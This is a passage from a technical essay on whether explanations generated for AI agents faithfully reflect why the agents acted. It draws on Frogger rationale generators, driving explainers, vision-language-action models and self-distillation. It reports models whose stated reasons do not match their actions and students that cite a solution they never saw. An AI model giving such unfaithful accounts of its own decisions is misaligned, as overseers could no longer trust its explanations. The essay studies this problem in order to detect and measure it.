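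However, the truck would be a cause only through the bunched cars. If the investigator removes the truck but keeps the cars bunched, the frog still moves up. "I moved up because of the truck" therefore misleads anyone who wants to know what the frog will do when cars bunch up for another reason. "Cars had bunched up, which often means a truck is coming" would be more accurate, although the explainer may know the part about trucks when the agent does not.

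Atrey and colleagues may have found a real case of such a clue. The saliency maps for their Amidar agent kept highlighting the displayed score. The game is deterministic, so the score could indicate the agent's place in a familiar sequence of moves. When they altered the displayed score, the agent played worse, by an amount that depended on the alteration. This suggests that the agent relied on the score in some way, although few people would cite the score as a reason for turning left.

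Ordinary play can hide the problem when a clue is perfect. Suppose the cars bunch up if and only if there is a truck. The window then shows whether the truck is there, so a rationale that mentions the truck adds no information about the board, and I(R; S | O, A) falls to zero. The rationale may still name the wrong thing. Testing this requires a board that ordinary play never produces, with bunched cars and no truck. The policy's window would look familiar, but the full board would be new to the explainer, which may partly account for an odd rationale.

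### A small window need not mean short-sightedness

A policy with a small window can have reasons that concern events several moves away, because its learned values include long-run consequences.

Suppose the agent sees the window from the earlier example many times in training, and half the time there is a truck just out of sight. Moving up is worth 5 in either case. Staying is worth 10 if there is no truck and −10 if there is one. Because the agent cannot tell the two cases apart, its entry for staying settles near the average, which is 0. So it moves up, even on boards where staying would have been better.

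If there had been no trucks in training, the entry for staying would have been 10 and the frog would have stayed. The trucks in training are therefore part of the reason the policy moves up, although the truck on the current board is not. A faithful rationale might be "when the road looks like this, a truck often comes from the left, so it is risky to stay". That sentence is equally faithful when no truck is coming, and it passes the outside-the-window test because it doesn't depend on which board the frog is on.

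Reaching the far bank of the river can also be a reason for the frog to move up, even when the policy cannot see the bank. Ward and colleagues hold that an agent intends an outcome of its action if another action would be just as good were it guaranteed to produce the same outcome. In their example, Alice waters her plants to make them grow, and would not bother if they were certain to grow anyway. Similarly, if staying put were guaranteed to get the frog across, moving up would have no advantage, and an agent trained under those conditions would not need to do it. This is consistent with the argument about the hidden truck, because the third step of that argument concerns facts about the present board, not outcomes the policy has learned to bring about.

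It is hard to know which outcomes the agent expects. Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020), in *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, point out that a Q-value adds up future rewards without recording where the agent expected them to come from. In their example, an agent can take either of two first moves, each leading to a different place where the best available reward is 2. Both moves are worth 2, so nobody can tell from the value of the starting point which route the agent expects to take. They conclude that nobody can reliably reconstruct the expected future from a finished Q-table, and that it has to be recorded during training.

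Yau and colleagues therefore add a second table, called a belief map. Whenever the agent updates a Q-value, it also updates, by the same proportion, an estimate of how often it will visit each later situation, with distant visits counting for less. This doesn't change what the agent learns to do. If both tables start at zero and the reward depends only on the situation and the move, multiplying the expected visits by their rewards and summing the results gives exactly the agent's Q-value. This guarantee does not hold for neural networks, although Yau and colleagues found the method worked well with them in practice.

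One experiment compared a well-trained blackjack agent with one that had learned from a small, fixed set of past experience. The poorly trained agent tended to stop drawing cards early, and its belief map showed that it overestimated its chance of going over 21. A faithful rationale for that agent would include this false forecast. An explainer that calculated the real odds would give better advice about blackjack but would miss the reason for the agent's caution.

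The complete view has the same limitation in Frogger. It can help an explainer work out where a log is going, but the agent's learned expectation is an average over the many boards that looked the same through its window. For a faithful long-term rationale, a record of training is more useful than a view of the rest of the board.

### Reasons that belong to the designer

Suppose a programmer writes the policy and includes the rule "go up if the square ahead is free" because trucks keep hitting frogs that wait. The danger from trucks is the programmer's reason for writing the rule, but the free square triggers it.

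The philosopher Fred Dretske distinguished triggering causes from structuring causes. *Dretske on Explaining Behavior* (Ludwig, 1993) illustrates the distinction with a thermostat. A fall in temperature triggers the thermostat to turn on the heater. The structuring cause is whatever somebody did earlier to connect the thermostat to the heater rather than, say, the washing machine. Both help explain why the heater comes on. For the frog, the triggering cause is what the policy receives now, and the structuring cause is the programmer's work or the training.

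Dretske argued that people ask for structuring causes when they ask why somebody acted. Ludwig objects that this would turn ordinary questions about reasons into questions about a person's learning history. People would still cite reasons to explain the behaviour of someone who had existed for only five minutes, Ludwig argues. Similarly, someone could copy the frog's finished Q-table into a new agent that has never met a truck, and the new agent would make the same moves.

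Ludwig's objection is persuasive for everyday questions about people, but a developer who asks why a frog moved may want either kind of answer. Knowing the trigger lets the developer predict how the existing policy will respond to another board, while knowing the structuring cause helps them decide what to change in the policy's rules or training. A rationale should make clear which of the two it offers, because "trucks are dangerous here" can sound like a report of something the frog has just seen.

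### Good reasons and the agent's own reasons

The complete-view rationale in the example does cite a good reason to leave the lane, since a truck is heading for the frog. Philosophers call a consideration that counts in favour of an action a normative reason, and a consideration for which someone acts a motivating reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) illustrates the difference with Othello, who kills Desdemona because he believes she has been unfaithful. She was faithful, so the infidelity that motivates him is not a fact and cannot be a normative reason. His false belief still explains what he does, and the entry classes such explanatory reasons as a third category.

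With the hidden truck, the mismatch is reversed. The reason for moving is real, but it is not the one the policy acted on. On most philosophical accounts, people can act for a reason only if they stand in some relation to it, such as knowing or believing it. A Q-table need not have beliefs in the human sense for the comparison to hold, if we substitute receiving something as input for believing it.

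Philosophers disagree about how strong the relation has to be. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, someone glances at a stopped clock that shows 5 p.m., which happens to be the right time, and leaves for an appointment. Those who think people must know a fact to act on it say this person got lucky and was not guided by the time. Others think a belief can be enough. The frog is in a weaker position than this person because it doesn't have even the equivalent of a belief about this particular truck.

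Philosophers also disagree about whether an unknown fact can bear on what someone ought to do. Suppose a person is about to flip a light switch at home, which will badly burn a neighbour through an unforeseeable coincidence. Judith Thomson accepted that the person ought not to flip it, while others hold that only facts within the person's perspective count. On the second view, the hidden truck isn't even a reason for the frog to move up, and on either view it isn't the reason the policy moved the frog.

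Knowing more can make it easier to give the wrong motivating reason. Ward and colleagues discuss a well-known case in which Louis, driving to his uncle's house to kill him, is so nervous that he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. Louis did not run over the pedestrian in order to kill his uncle, because he did not know who the pedestrian was. A bystander who knew about the plan and the pedestrian's identity would have good reason to suspect murder, while one who saw only a nervous driver lose control would come closer to the truth.

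The complete view can also mislead when the agent's input is wrong. If a fault puts a non-existent car in the frog's window and the frog steps aside, the faithful rationale is "there was a car ahead". An explainer given the correct board has no car to cite, so it may give some other reason, which could describe the board accurately without being why the frog moved.

An explainer can still mention the truck in at least three ways, each of which makes a different claim.

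| Role of the truck | Example | The claim is false if |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's reason | "I moved up to get out of the truck's way." | The truck could not have affected the choice |
| Background | "A truck was coming, although the agent could not see it." | There was no truck, or the agent could see it |
| Forecast | "If the frog had stayed, the truck would have hit it." | The truck would have missed |

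The second and third sentences can both be true of a frog with a small window, and they may be more useful than the faithful reason to someone who wants to know whether the move was wise. But the forecast comes from the explainer. "The agent expected the truck to hit it" would be a claim about the policy, and checking it would require something like the record that Yau and colleagues keep during training.

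The published Frogger rationales are in the first person. When a rationale starts with "I moved" and has a "because" or a "so" in the middle, readers are likely to take background and forecasts as the agent's own reasons.

### The shovel and the chicken shed

People also sometimes explain a choice by something that played no part in it. In *The Split Brain Revisited* (Scientific American, 1998), the neuroscientist Michael Gazzaniga describes a patient with severe epilepsy. Surgeons had treated it by cutting the main bundle of nerve fibres between the two halves of the patient's brain, so experimenters could show each hemisphere a picture that the other did not see. The right hemisphere saw a snow scene and the left saw a bird's foot, and each had to choose a matching picture. The left hand, which the right hemisphere controls, pointed to a shovel, and the right hand pointed to a chicken.

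Gazzaniga and a colleague, Joseph LeDoux, then asked why the left hand was pointing to the shovel. Only the left hemisphere could speak, and it had not seen the snow. It immediately answered that the shovel was for cleaning out the chicken shed. They called this ability to find explanations "the interpreter".

The right hemisphere corresponds to the policy here, and the left to the rationale generator. The explanation draws on the bird's foot and the matching chicken, but the right hemisphere, which chose the shovel, never saw the bird's foot. If the experimenters had replaced the bird's foot with a flower bed, the left hand should still have pointed to the shovel, but the explanation might well have been about gardening.

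This case is hard because both hemispheres belong to one person, who in a sense received both pictures. If the whole person counts as the policy, the bird's foot is inside the window. The argument can exclude it as a reason only if the policy is just the part of the person that made the choice. In Frogger, the policy is easy to identify because it and the generator are separate programs. This is harder when a single network both acts and explains, as a language model may do.

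The separation between the hemispheres may also be less complete than the classic account suggests. According to *Visual integration across fixation*, a study of a patient known as DDC, evidence is growing that split-brain patients can detect and locate objects anywhere in their visual field, whether they respond in words or with either hand. Gazzaniga's interpretation could still be right, because detecting that something appeared on the left is not the same as recognising a snow scene. But the two hemispheres seem to share more visual information than expected, and the argument applies only to information that was unavailable to the hemisphere that made the choice.

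## Is it enough to give the explainer the policy's own window?

A focused-view generator can't mention a truck outside the policy's window, but it can still mention a visible car that didn't affect the move. In the published example from the road, the frog steps right and the rationale mentions cars to the left and in front. If the policy were the crude rule "go up if the square ahead is free, otherwise step right", the car in front would be a reason for the move, but the car on the left would not, because the rule doesn't depend on that square.

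Now suppose the rule is "go up if the square ahead is free, otherwise go left if that square is free, otherwise go right". On the same board this policy also steps right, but both cars are reasons for the move. A generator that receives only the window and the action gets the same input from both policies, so it cannot match its rationale to the policy. A rationale that cites the car on the left will be accurate for this policy but wrong for the first.

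The generator lacks information about the policy, so a wider view of the board would not help. Someone who has read the rule can explain every move from the window alone. The Frogger generators lack this information because they never receive the agent's Q-values.

Ehsan and colleagues also don't say whether the Q-learning agent, like the generator, received the number of lives left. If it didn't, a rationale like "I only have one life left, so I played it safe" would cite information the agent didn't have, just as a rationale about a hidden truck would.

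### Visible objects that do nothing

*CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests for driving models, sorts objects by what would happen without them. An object is active if removing it from the last two seconds would have changed the car's speed, acceleration or heading. It is dormant if it has no effect yet but could have one within half a second, like a pedestrian about to step off the kerb. A visible object with no influence on the car, such as a vehicle parked on the shoulder, is a distractor.

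These labels record what a language model and human reviewers judged should matter in a scene, not what a particular policy responds to. To find out what the policy responds to, an investigator has to change something inside the window and see whether the policy's choice changes.

A Q-table makes it easy to check whether a particular car influenced the agent's move. Suppose the row for the current window has 6 for right, −9 for up and −8 for left. The agent expects up and left to end badly, but each value is for the window as a whole, so the investigator can't tell from this row which car is responsible. The investigator can look up the row for the same window without the car on the left. If the value for left rises to 7, the agent would have gone left, and the car was a reason for going right. If the values barely change, the rationale should probably leave that car out.

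### Three degrees of sharing

An explainer can share more with the policy than its view of the board.

| What they share | What this would mean in Frogger | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The observation | The generator receives the agent's 7×7 window | It cites a visible car that did not affect the move |
| Internal signals | It also receives the Q-values, or weights for the squares the agent relied on | The signals leave out part of the decision, or the wording does not follow them |
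| The model | One network chooses the move and writes the rationale | The move and the rationale depend on different parts of the input |

The Frogger generators share at most the observation. Researchers have tried both of the other arrangements, mostly with self-driving cars.

### An explainer that looks where the controller looks

In *Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles*, Kim, Rohrbach and colleagues (2018) distinguish rationalizations, which justify behaviour after the fact, from introspective explanations, which draw on the system's internal state. They built both kinds for the same driving controller.

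The controller receives the four latest frames from a dashboard camera, along with the car's motion and navigation information, and predicts the car's acceleration and change of course. A neural network first turns the picture into a grid of 12 by 20 regions, each described by 64 numbers. An attention map then gives every region a weight, and the 240 weights add up to 1. The controller works with the weighted sum

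y = Σᵢ cᵢ xᵢ

where xᵢ is the description of region i and cᵢ is its weight. A region with a weight near zero contributes almost nothing. The controller learns the weights by imitating human drivers, and Kim and colleagues can add a penalty that makes it concentrate on fewer regions.

A second network, the explainer, takes a stretch of video and describes what the car is doing and why, for example "the car slows down" and "because the light is red". It always receives the controller's predicted acceleration and change of course. Kim and colleagues compared three ways of choosing which parts of the picture the explainer uses.

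With strongly aligned attention, the explainer has no attention map of its own and receives the controller's weighted sums. If the controller gives no weight to a parked van, the explainer gets no information from that part of the picture either. This view is narrower than the policy's own window because it leaves out whatever the policy received but gave no weight to.

With weakly aligned attention, the explainer learns its own map but pays a penalty for departing from the controller's:

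L = λ Σₜ Σᵢ cₜᵢ (log cₜᵢ − log eₜᵢ)

Here cₜᵢ and eₜᵢ are the weights that the controller and the explainer give region i at time t, and λ sets how much the penalty counts. The double sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two maps, added up over time. It is zero when the maps are identical. Suppose there are only two regions, a traffic light and everything else, and the controller puts 90% of its weight on the light. If the explainer puts 50% on the light, the divergence is about 0.37. If it puts only 10% there, the divergence is about 1.76. The penalty is heaviest when the explainer gives little weight to something that the controller weighted strongly. Kim and colleagues trained the controller first and then froze it, so the penalty changes the explainer and not the driving.

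The unconstrained version has its own map and no penalty. Kim and colleagues call its output rationalization. Of the three versions, it is the closest to the focused-view Frogger generator because it receives the controller's pictures and actions but can select its own evidence.

### What the scores measured

Kim and colleagues compared the explainers' reasons with reasons written by people who had watched the same videos. Their main score was CIDEr-D, which measures overlap in wording and gives more weight to phrases that are rare across the data. They also asked human judges to rate the reasons for 250 stretches of video, and counted a reason as correct if at least two of three judges thought it was.

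| Explainer | CIDEr-D, ordinary controller map | CIDEr-D, most concentrated map tested | Judged correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 61.99 | – | 64.0% |
| Strongly aligned | 62.24 | 66.09 | 62.4% |
| Weakly aligned | 64.19 | 69.52 | 66.0% |

The difference between 61.99 and 69.52 reflects both alignment and a controller that had to concentrate its attention. With the ordinary controller map, strong alignment added only 0.25 points and weak alignment 2.2. Gains were larger when the controller also had to concentrate its attention, but this made it drive slightly worse, with its average acceleration error rising from 2.29 to 2.68 metres per second squared.

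The judges' ratings are even closer together, corresponding to 160, 156 and 165 correct reasons out of 250. The largest gap, nine reasons, could easily be due to chance, so the ranking is weak evidence that any version was better than another, even by the judges' own standard.

That standard was agreement with people. The annotators were explaining what a human driver had done, and neither they nor the judges had access to the controller's computations. Suppose the controller brakes because of the brake lights ahead, but the annotator writes "because the light is red". An explainer that faithfully mentioned the brake lights would lose points. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their training explanations are observers' rationalizations, and that nobody can obtain a human account of what the controller was "thinking". They describe the improvement as a gain in plausibility.

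Strong alignment is the strictest form of sharing in the study, yet it did worst with the judges. If this was more than chance, Kim and colleagues offer a reasonable guess about why. A good controller has to attend to places where something important might be, such as a corner where there could be a stop sign. When there is no sign, a person explaining the drive wouldn't mention the corner. The strongly aligned explainer has to generate its reason from whatever the controller attended to, and these empty places may make its explanations worse. The weakly aligned explainer can attend to other places when the controller's map is unhelpful. That may make its sentences more natural, but it can also cite something the controller gave little weight.

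Alignment can still correct an obvious mistake. In one example, the controller's map covered the vehicle in front. The aligned explainers gave reasons such as "because the car in front is moving slowly", while the unconstrained explainer missed that vehicle and gave "because it's turning to the right".

Even a perfectly shared attention map would not fully explain the controller's behavior. Kim and colleagues note that a region with high attention may have no causal effect on the driving. In earlier work, a filter that kept only regions with a demonstrable effect removed about 60% of the highlighted pixels. The map also covers only the image, so it cannot show that the controller slowed down because of the speed or navigation information it received separately. Finally, the map shows where the controller attended but not what mattered there. High attention on a traffic light could mean that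 the controller stopped because the light was red or because there was a junction.

### Explanations built from attended facts

The last of these gaps is smaller if the policy attends to facts instead of patches of an image. In *Inherently Explainable Reinforcement Learning in Natural Language*, Peng, Riedl and Ammanabrolu (2021) built such an agent for text adventures, where the player reads descriptions and types commands.

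As the agent explores, a language model answers questions such as "What am I carrying?" from the game's text. The answers form a graph of short facts, grouped by what objects are like, what the player has, what is in the room, and where things are. The policy gives these facts attention weights when it chooses a command, and the explainer puts the facts with the highest weights into fixed templates. When the agent takes a jewelled egg from a nest, the explanation is "egg is interactable".

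This explainer isn't trained to say what a human player would say, so it doesn't tend to add good reasons of its own. The design also didn't reduce performance much. Across nine games, the agent averaged 28.2% of the available score, compared with 30.8% for the best of four other agents.

Forty people compared the facts it gave as explanations with phrases that another attention mechanism had picked out of the game's text. They preferred the facts for confidence, human-likeness and understandability, although some found them robotic. Both kinds of explanation came from attention, so the study doesn't show how the facts would compare with fluent but invented reasons like the Frogger rationales.

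The explanations do not cover the whole decision either. The policy also reads the game's text directly, and a phrase there could affect the command without becoming a fact in the graph. Peng and colleagues found that many unsatisfactory explanations involved a reason that did not fit the kinds of fact they had chosen to extract, or an error in the graph. An explanation can be faithful despite such an error. If the graph wrongly places a lamp in the room and the agent acts on that, "lamp is in room" is false about the game but may be the true reason for the action.

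Peng and colleagues added longer explanations that connect an action to later steps towards the goal, such as taking the egg in order to open it. To choose the steps, they analysed hundreds of finished games and used a language model trained on human play. People found that the longer explanations gave a better idea of the agent's goals. But the information used to choose the steps comes from outside the policy, so the safeguard for the short explanations no longer holds.

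### Giving a language model the decision path

Peng and colleagues had to design the agent around its explanations. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, worked with agents they could only observe from outside. Their method has three steps:

1. They train a decision tree to imitate the agent. A decision tree is a branching series of yes-or-no questions that ends in an action.
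2. For the move they want to explain, they follow the tree from the first question to the action. The answers along the way form a decision path, such as "room (2, 2) contains rubble" and "room (0, 3) has been explored".
3. They give the path and the action to a language model, with an instruction to explain this agent's choice rather than work out a rationale of its own.

Zhang and colleagues' main experiment closely resembles the example of the two Frogger rules. In a simulated search-and-rescue mission, an engineer clears rubble from a grid of 20 rooms and a medic treats the victims. The researchers wrote three policies. Under Rescue, the agents deal with rubble and victims as soon as they find them. Under Search, they explore every room first. Under Fixed, they follow a set route and ignore everything else. Some situations are ambiguous because Search and Rescue lead to the same move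 and differ only afterwards.

GPT-4 wrote each explanation from the decision path, from the current observation and a sample of the agent's behaviour in other situations, or from only the observation and the action. An expert then checked by hand how often the explanations identified the right strategy.

| Actual strategy | Decision path | Sample of behaviour | Observation and action only |
|---|---|---|---|
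| Rescue, ambiguous situations | 90% | 60% | 70% |
| Search, ambiguous situations | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| Fixed | 80% | 5% | 0% |

Without the path, GPT-4 tended to explain the agent's behavior as an attempt to rescue people. That is a sensible guess about a rescue mission, and it was often right when the agent was following Rescue, but it was always wrong when the agent was following Search. Zhang and colleagues had written the policies, so they could check the explanations against the agents' real strategies, which neither the Frogger studies nor Kim and colleagues could do. Their result is the clearest evidence here that the policy's own observation is not enough for the explainer.

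The size of the advantage is less certain. Each figure comes from only about 20 explanations. The language model also received the path in plain English and the other information as rows of ones and zeros, which are harder to read. Better formatting might have helped it learn more from the sample of behaviour. But formatting could not have fixed the basic problem with giving the model only the observation, which is that an ambiguous situation looks the same under both strategies.

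The path also revealed the strategy much more clearly than the exact goal. In the ambiguous Search situations, only 35% of explanations named the right destination.

Zhang and colleagues also looked for hallucinations, which are false statements or faulty reasoning in the explanations. GPT-4 produced far fewer when given the decision path than when given the alternatives. It sometimes produced more with the sample of behaviour than with no information about the agent's behaviour, apparently because it answered more cautiously when it had less information. An earlier version of the work, *Explaining Agent Behavior with Large Language Models* (2023), found the same pattern for factual errors about the Fixed agent in a smaller test with 30 explanations in total.

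Readers do not reliably catch these errors. When 29 people marked what they thought was wrong in the explanations, their marks had no significant relationship to the real hallucinations (p = 0.61). Some preferred an explanation they knew did not fit the agent's strategy, because it could have been true of another agent.

The path can also show that something visible did not affect the decision. In a conversation published with the 2023 version, a user asks why the medic did not consider a victim in another room. The victim is missing from the path, so the language model answers that either the observation failed to capture the victim or the medic left the victim out of the decision. A generator given only the window would have been more likely to make up a reason why the medic went the other way.

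However, the path shows how the tree reached the action, not how the agent did. The trees chose the same action as the original policy 83% to 100% of the time in search and rescue, 78% in Pacman, and 75% in a simple navigation task. Zhang and colleagues produce an explanation only when the tree and the policy agree on the action. This removes the obvious failures, but the two Frogger rules also gave the same action for different reasons. Zhang and colleagues accept that their method cannot guarantee that an explanation reflects the agent's actual decision process, but they think it only has to be faithful enough for its purpose.

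A stricter check measures how well the extracted rules fit the agent across many situations. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* (Veronese, Zorzi and colleagues, 2026) does this separately for each action, since rules may describe an agent's braking well but its turning badly. It also measures how much each feature contributes to the rules. A person lists the features in advance, so if the agent relies on something not on the list, the rules can at best pick up a listed feature that tends to occur with it.

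### When one model drives and explains

Many recent driving systems put the policy and the explainer in one model. A vision-language-action model receives camera images and other information, writes some reasoning, and then plans the car's path for the next few seconds. The same inputs are available for both the reasoning and the plan, and the plan can also depend on the reasoning. Even so, two studies found that the two can be inconsistent.

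Song, Huai and colleagues (2025), in *More Than Meets the Eye*, trained such models on about 50,000 driving situations. The input was camera images and text describing the car's current motion, recent positions and route. They then trained other versions without some of this information and compared the driving in a simulator, using a standard score.

The full model scored 92.4, and a version that had no images and wrote no reasoning scored 92.5. A version that kept the images and reasoning but not the text scored 79.2. The models had apparently learned to continue the car's recent motion, which works well much of the time. These scores are averages, so the images could still have affected the plan in some situations.

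The model's attention fits this account. While writing the reasoning, its last layer put about 12% of its attention on the images and 10% on the text about the car, compared with less than 2% on the images and 27% on that text while planning. As with the maps in Kim and colleagues' controller, attention alone does not prove that an input affects the output, so Song and colleagues also mirrored the sideways part of the car's recent movement and left the images unchanged. In every case they inspected, the reasoning still fitted the scene while the plan followed the mirrored movement, so the model might give correct reasons for a left turn and then plan a right turn.

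The reasoning in these models is therefore much like a complete-view rationale, because it refers to pedestrians and traffic lights that the plan hardly uses. The images are formally part of the policy's input, so the argument about the hidden truck does not rule them out as reasons. An experiment is needed to show that they have little effect.

In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) tested four existing models without retraining them. They edited a model's reasoning before it planned, for instance by changing "nudge left" to "nudge right", and measured how far the planned path moved. They subtracted the movement caused by a paraphrase, so that a response to wording alone would not be counted as a response to meaning.

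In two of the models, AutoVLA and ORION, deleting the reasoning or replacing it with filler generally moved the path more than changing its meaning. Reversing ORION's stated decision had no more effect than paraphrasing it. NVIDIA's Alpamayo-1.5 responded most to changes in meaning. Its largest average shift was 0.64 metres, about a fifth of the 3.28 metres caused by blanking its cameras. This shows that the path depends on a good deal besides the stated reason, but not that the model mostly ignores its reasoning, because blanking the cameras is a much more drastic change than editing a sentence.

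Manalu and colleagues then edited the images to remove objects that the models had named as reasons. The new reasoning consistently stopped mentioning the missing object, but the path did not always change to match. In one case, Alpamayo-1.5 had planned to nudge right because of a stopped truck. With the truck removed, its reasoning switched to nudging left because of another vehicle, but the path stayed about the same.

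They also checked whether the unedited reasoning at least described the plan. When Alpamayo-1.5's reasoning included a move to the left or right, its path ended on that side in only 71 of 155 cases, no better than a coin toss. Some of these mismatches may not be real contradictions, because a car can nudge left within its lane while the road bends right. AutoVLA's path matched the direction in its reasoning in 187 of 202 cases on one data set, although changing the reasoning's content had little effect on the path.

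AutoVLA's high score shows why agreement between words and actions is not enough for faithfulness. The model also receives driving instructions, and an instruction to turn left could produce both the sentence about going left and the path to the left, without either depending on the other. If the sentence then adds "because the lane ahead is blocked", the stated direction will match the path whether or not the blocked lane influenced it.

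## What if the people who wrote the training rationales saw more than the generator does?

The policy, the rationale generator, and the players whose explanations the generator learned to reproduce each had their own view of the Frogger board. The players saw the whole board and explained each move after making it. The focused-view generator had to produce the same explanations from a 7×7 window.

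Suppose a player on the river steps left because a log is approaching from outside the window. The training example then pairs a sentence about the log with a window that doesn't show it. Training pushes the network to give that sentence a high probability. The focused-view generator can therefore learn to mention objects outside its window, even though it can't tell whether they are there.

The players also had information about what happened after a move, which neither generator receives. They spoke after moving, so they had already seen what the move led to, and in the replay at the end they could edit a sentence knowing how the whole game had gone.

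### What the best focused-view generator produces

As before, S is the board, O is the window and A is the move. Let Y be the rationale the player gave. The usual training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability q that the generator assigned to that rationale, so the loss is high when the generator considered the player's words unlikely. For one window o and one move a, the average loss is

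−Σ p(y | o, a) log q(y | o, a) = H(Y | o, a) + KL(p ‖ q)

where the sum runs over all possible rationales y, and p(y | o, a) is how often players give each one. The generator cannot change the first term. The second is the KL divergence, which is zero only when q and p are identical. The best possible generator is therefore

q*(y | o, a) = p(y | o, a) = Σ p(s | o, a) p(y | s, a)

This sum runs over all boards s that look like o through the window. The best focused-view generator reproduces the average of what players say on those boards, weighted by how common each board is when players make that move.

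A generator with the full board could reduce its loss further, to H(Y | S, A). The difference between the two is

H(Y | O, A) − H(Y | S, A) = I(Y; S | O, A)

A generator that sees only part of the board has an extra loss equal to how much the players' words reveal about the hidden part. More training or a larger network cannot remove this extra loss. Some loss also remains with the full board, because two players may explain the same move on the same board differently. Training pushes the generator towards averages over the players' explanations, but it can't have learned these averages exactly from only about two thousand examples.

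### An example with a log

Suppose a set of boards look identical inside the window, but on 40% of them a log is approaching from just outside it. Players make the same move on all of these boards, and they mention the log if and only if it is there. The best focused-view generator then mentions the log 40% of the time, whether or not it is there.

| | Rationale mentions the log | Rationale does not mention it |
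|---|---|---|
| Log is approaching | 16% | 24% |
| No log | 24% | 36% |

Three in five rationales that mention a log refer to one that doesn't exist. The players' words show whether there is a log, so I(Y; S | O, A) is about 0.97 bits.

Averaging over the two cases can produce a fluent, detailed sentence rather than a vague one that hedges between them. Once the network has produced "the next log", the rest of the sentence follows the rationales of players who had seen a log.

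If the generator always gives the most probable rationale instead of sampling, it never mentions the log in this example, even on the 40% of boards that have one. If 60% of the boards had a log, it would mention the log on every board.

Seeing the move can make the generator's rationales more or less accurate. Suppose instead that players with this window step left mainly when they see the log coming, so that 90% of those who step left have seen one. The generator learns to mention the log in 90% of rationales for a step to the left, and for human players it is usually right. If it then explains the moves of an agent that sees only the window and always steps left there, 54% of its rationales will mention a log that isn't there, because the log is still present on only 40% of the boards. The generator makes this error because it treats a step to the left as evidence of a log, even though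 this agent steps left whether or not there is one.

The outside-the-window test does not detect this error. Adding or removing the log does not change the generator's input, so its rationales stay the same. An investigator has to check whether the objects in each rationale are in the policy's window.

### The object that wasn't there

One participant in the perception study had "very low confidence" in the random and focused-view rationales because they referred to "an object not present or wrong time sequence". Averaging over hidden boards is a likely source of such mistakes in the focused-view rationales, but nobody has shown that it caused the ones this participant described. The comment covered both kinds of rationale, and the random ones usually came from a different situation, so they may have been the only ones that mentioned an absent object. A network trained on so little data could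 also have made the mistakes for other reasons.

A researcher could settle the matter by counting how many of the objects named in the rationales are in the window, elsewhere on the board or nowhere. If averaging is the cause, the focused-view generator should name absent objects most often for windows where players tended to talk about something outside the window.

The complete-view generator may have a mild form of the same problem. Its training noise hid random squares but left the player's sentence unchanged, so some examples paired a sentence about a truck with a board with the truck hidden. This would be rarer for objects that cover several squares, since the noise would have to hide all of them.

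### Students that refer to a solution they never received

Recent training methods for language models create the same mismatch on purpose. In on-policy self-distillation, one model is both student and teacher. The student receives a maths problem and writes an attempt. The teacher also receives a reference solution and, at each point in the student's attempt, gives a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. The teacher corresponds to the Frogger players, and the reference solution to the hidden part of the board.

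Du, Xie and colleagues (2026) compared three kinds of extra information for the teacher in *Learning from a Thoughtful Teacher*. They first measured how many of 725 competition problems the model could solve in eight attempts when given that information. They then trained students and tested them on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, giving them only the questions.

| Extra information | Problems solved with it | Student's later score without it |
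|---|---|---|
| None | 76.4% | 66% (no such training) |
| Full solution | 95.9% | 56% |
| Plan of the solution | 99.4% | 56% |
| List of subproblems | 99.2% | 63% |

The information made the teacher much better at the problems, but every student did worse than the original model. The students also wrote phrases such as "the given solution" during the test, when nobody had given them one. Du and colleagues do not say how often this happened.

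The drop in scores could be due to chance. Robert and Qader (2026), in *One Symptom, Three Levers*, a review of self-distillation, warn that AIME has only thirty questions, so each question is worth more than three points, and two runs with different random seeds can differ by as much as fifteen points. Chance is much less likely to explain the references to a missing solution.

Du and colleagues also looked for the source of these references. They gave the teacher a diagram of the solution's steps, found places where it disagreed strongly with the student, and had the teacher continue the text from there. Within 16 tokens, the continuations contained 507 explicit references to the private diagram and only 64 recognisable attempts to correct a mistake. Much of the strongest feedback therefore pushed the student towards text that made sense only with the diagram in view.

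Hossain, Kousar and Tourni (2026), in *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning*, prove the same averaging result for this kind of training. If the student receives z and the teacher also receives r, the student can at best match the teacher's average over all values of r compatible with z. The remaining loss is I(A; R | Z), where A is now the next token. This loss has no extra term for differences between speakers, because the student learns from the teacher's full set of probabilities rather than from one sampled sentence.

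They note that their actual training method caps large contributions to the loss, so the result describes it only approximately. They also note that a reference solution follows from the problem, so a capable enough student could work it out. This is an important difference from Frogger, where even the most capable student can't infer a log outside the window unless something inside the window indicates it.

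Leakage does not always grow with training. *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models* (2026) measured the proportion of a student's outputs that leaked the teacher's extra information on TauBench, a test for agents that use tools. The proportion did not increase during training, though the student may still have leaked at a steady rate.

Du and colleagues try to reduce the mismatch by restricting the teacher to the steps the student has already reached and the ones that come next. They also give less weight to feedback that is extremely surprising given the student's predictions, since such surprise is often a sign of leakage. Averaged over four competitions, the method solved 72.5% of problems in eight attempts, 6.7 percentage points more than standard self-distillation. The gain is for the whole method, so it doesn't show how much the restricted view contributed.

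Hossain and colleagues instead choose which attempts to learn from. When their smallest model resumed a failed attempt partway through, it reached the right answer 37% of the time without the reference solution and 77% with it. For attempts that had originally succeeded, the figures were 95% and 99%. They therefore train mostly on successful attempts, where the solution makes little difference. This improved scores by 3.2 to 3.8 points across three model sizes, while the gain from the standard method shrank from 3.1 points for the smallest model to 0.1 for the largest. Most of these results come from single training runs, and they measure whether answers are correct, not whether the model refers to a solution it can't see.

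Robert and Qader conclude that extra information for the teacher helps only if the student can reconstruct it from what it has at test time. They cite a driving system in which one agent learned from the exact layout of the scene and a second learned to imitate it from camera images, which worked because the layout could be recovered from the images. By the same rule, training rationales for the focused-view generator shouldn't mention a log that has never entered the frog's window. They could reasonably mention a log that has just left the window if the generator also received the previous few windows.

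### Comparisons with scans that the generator never had

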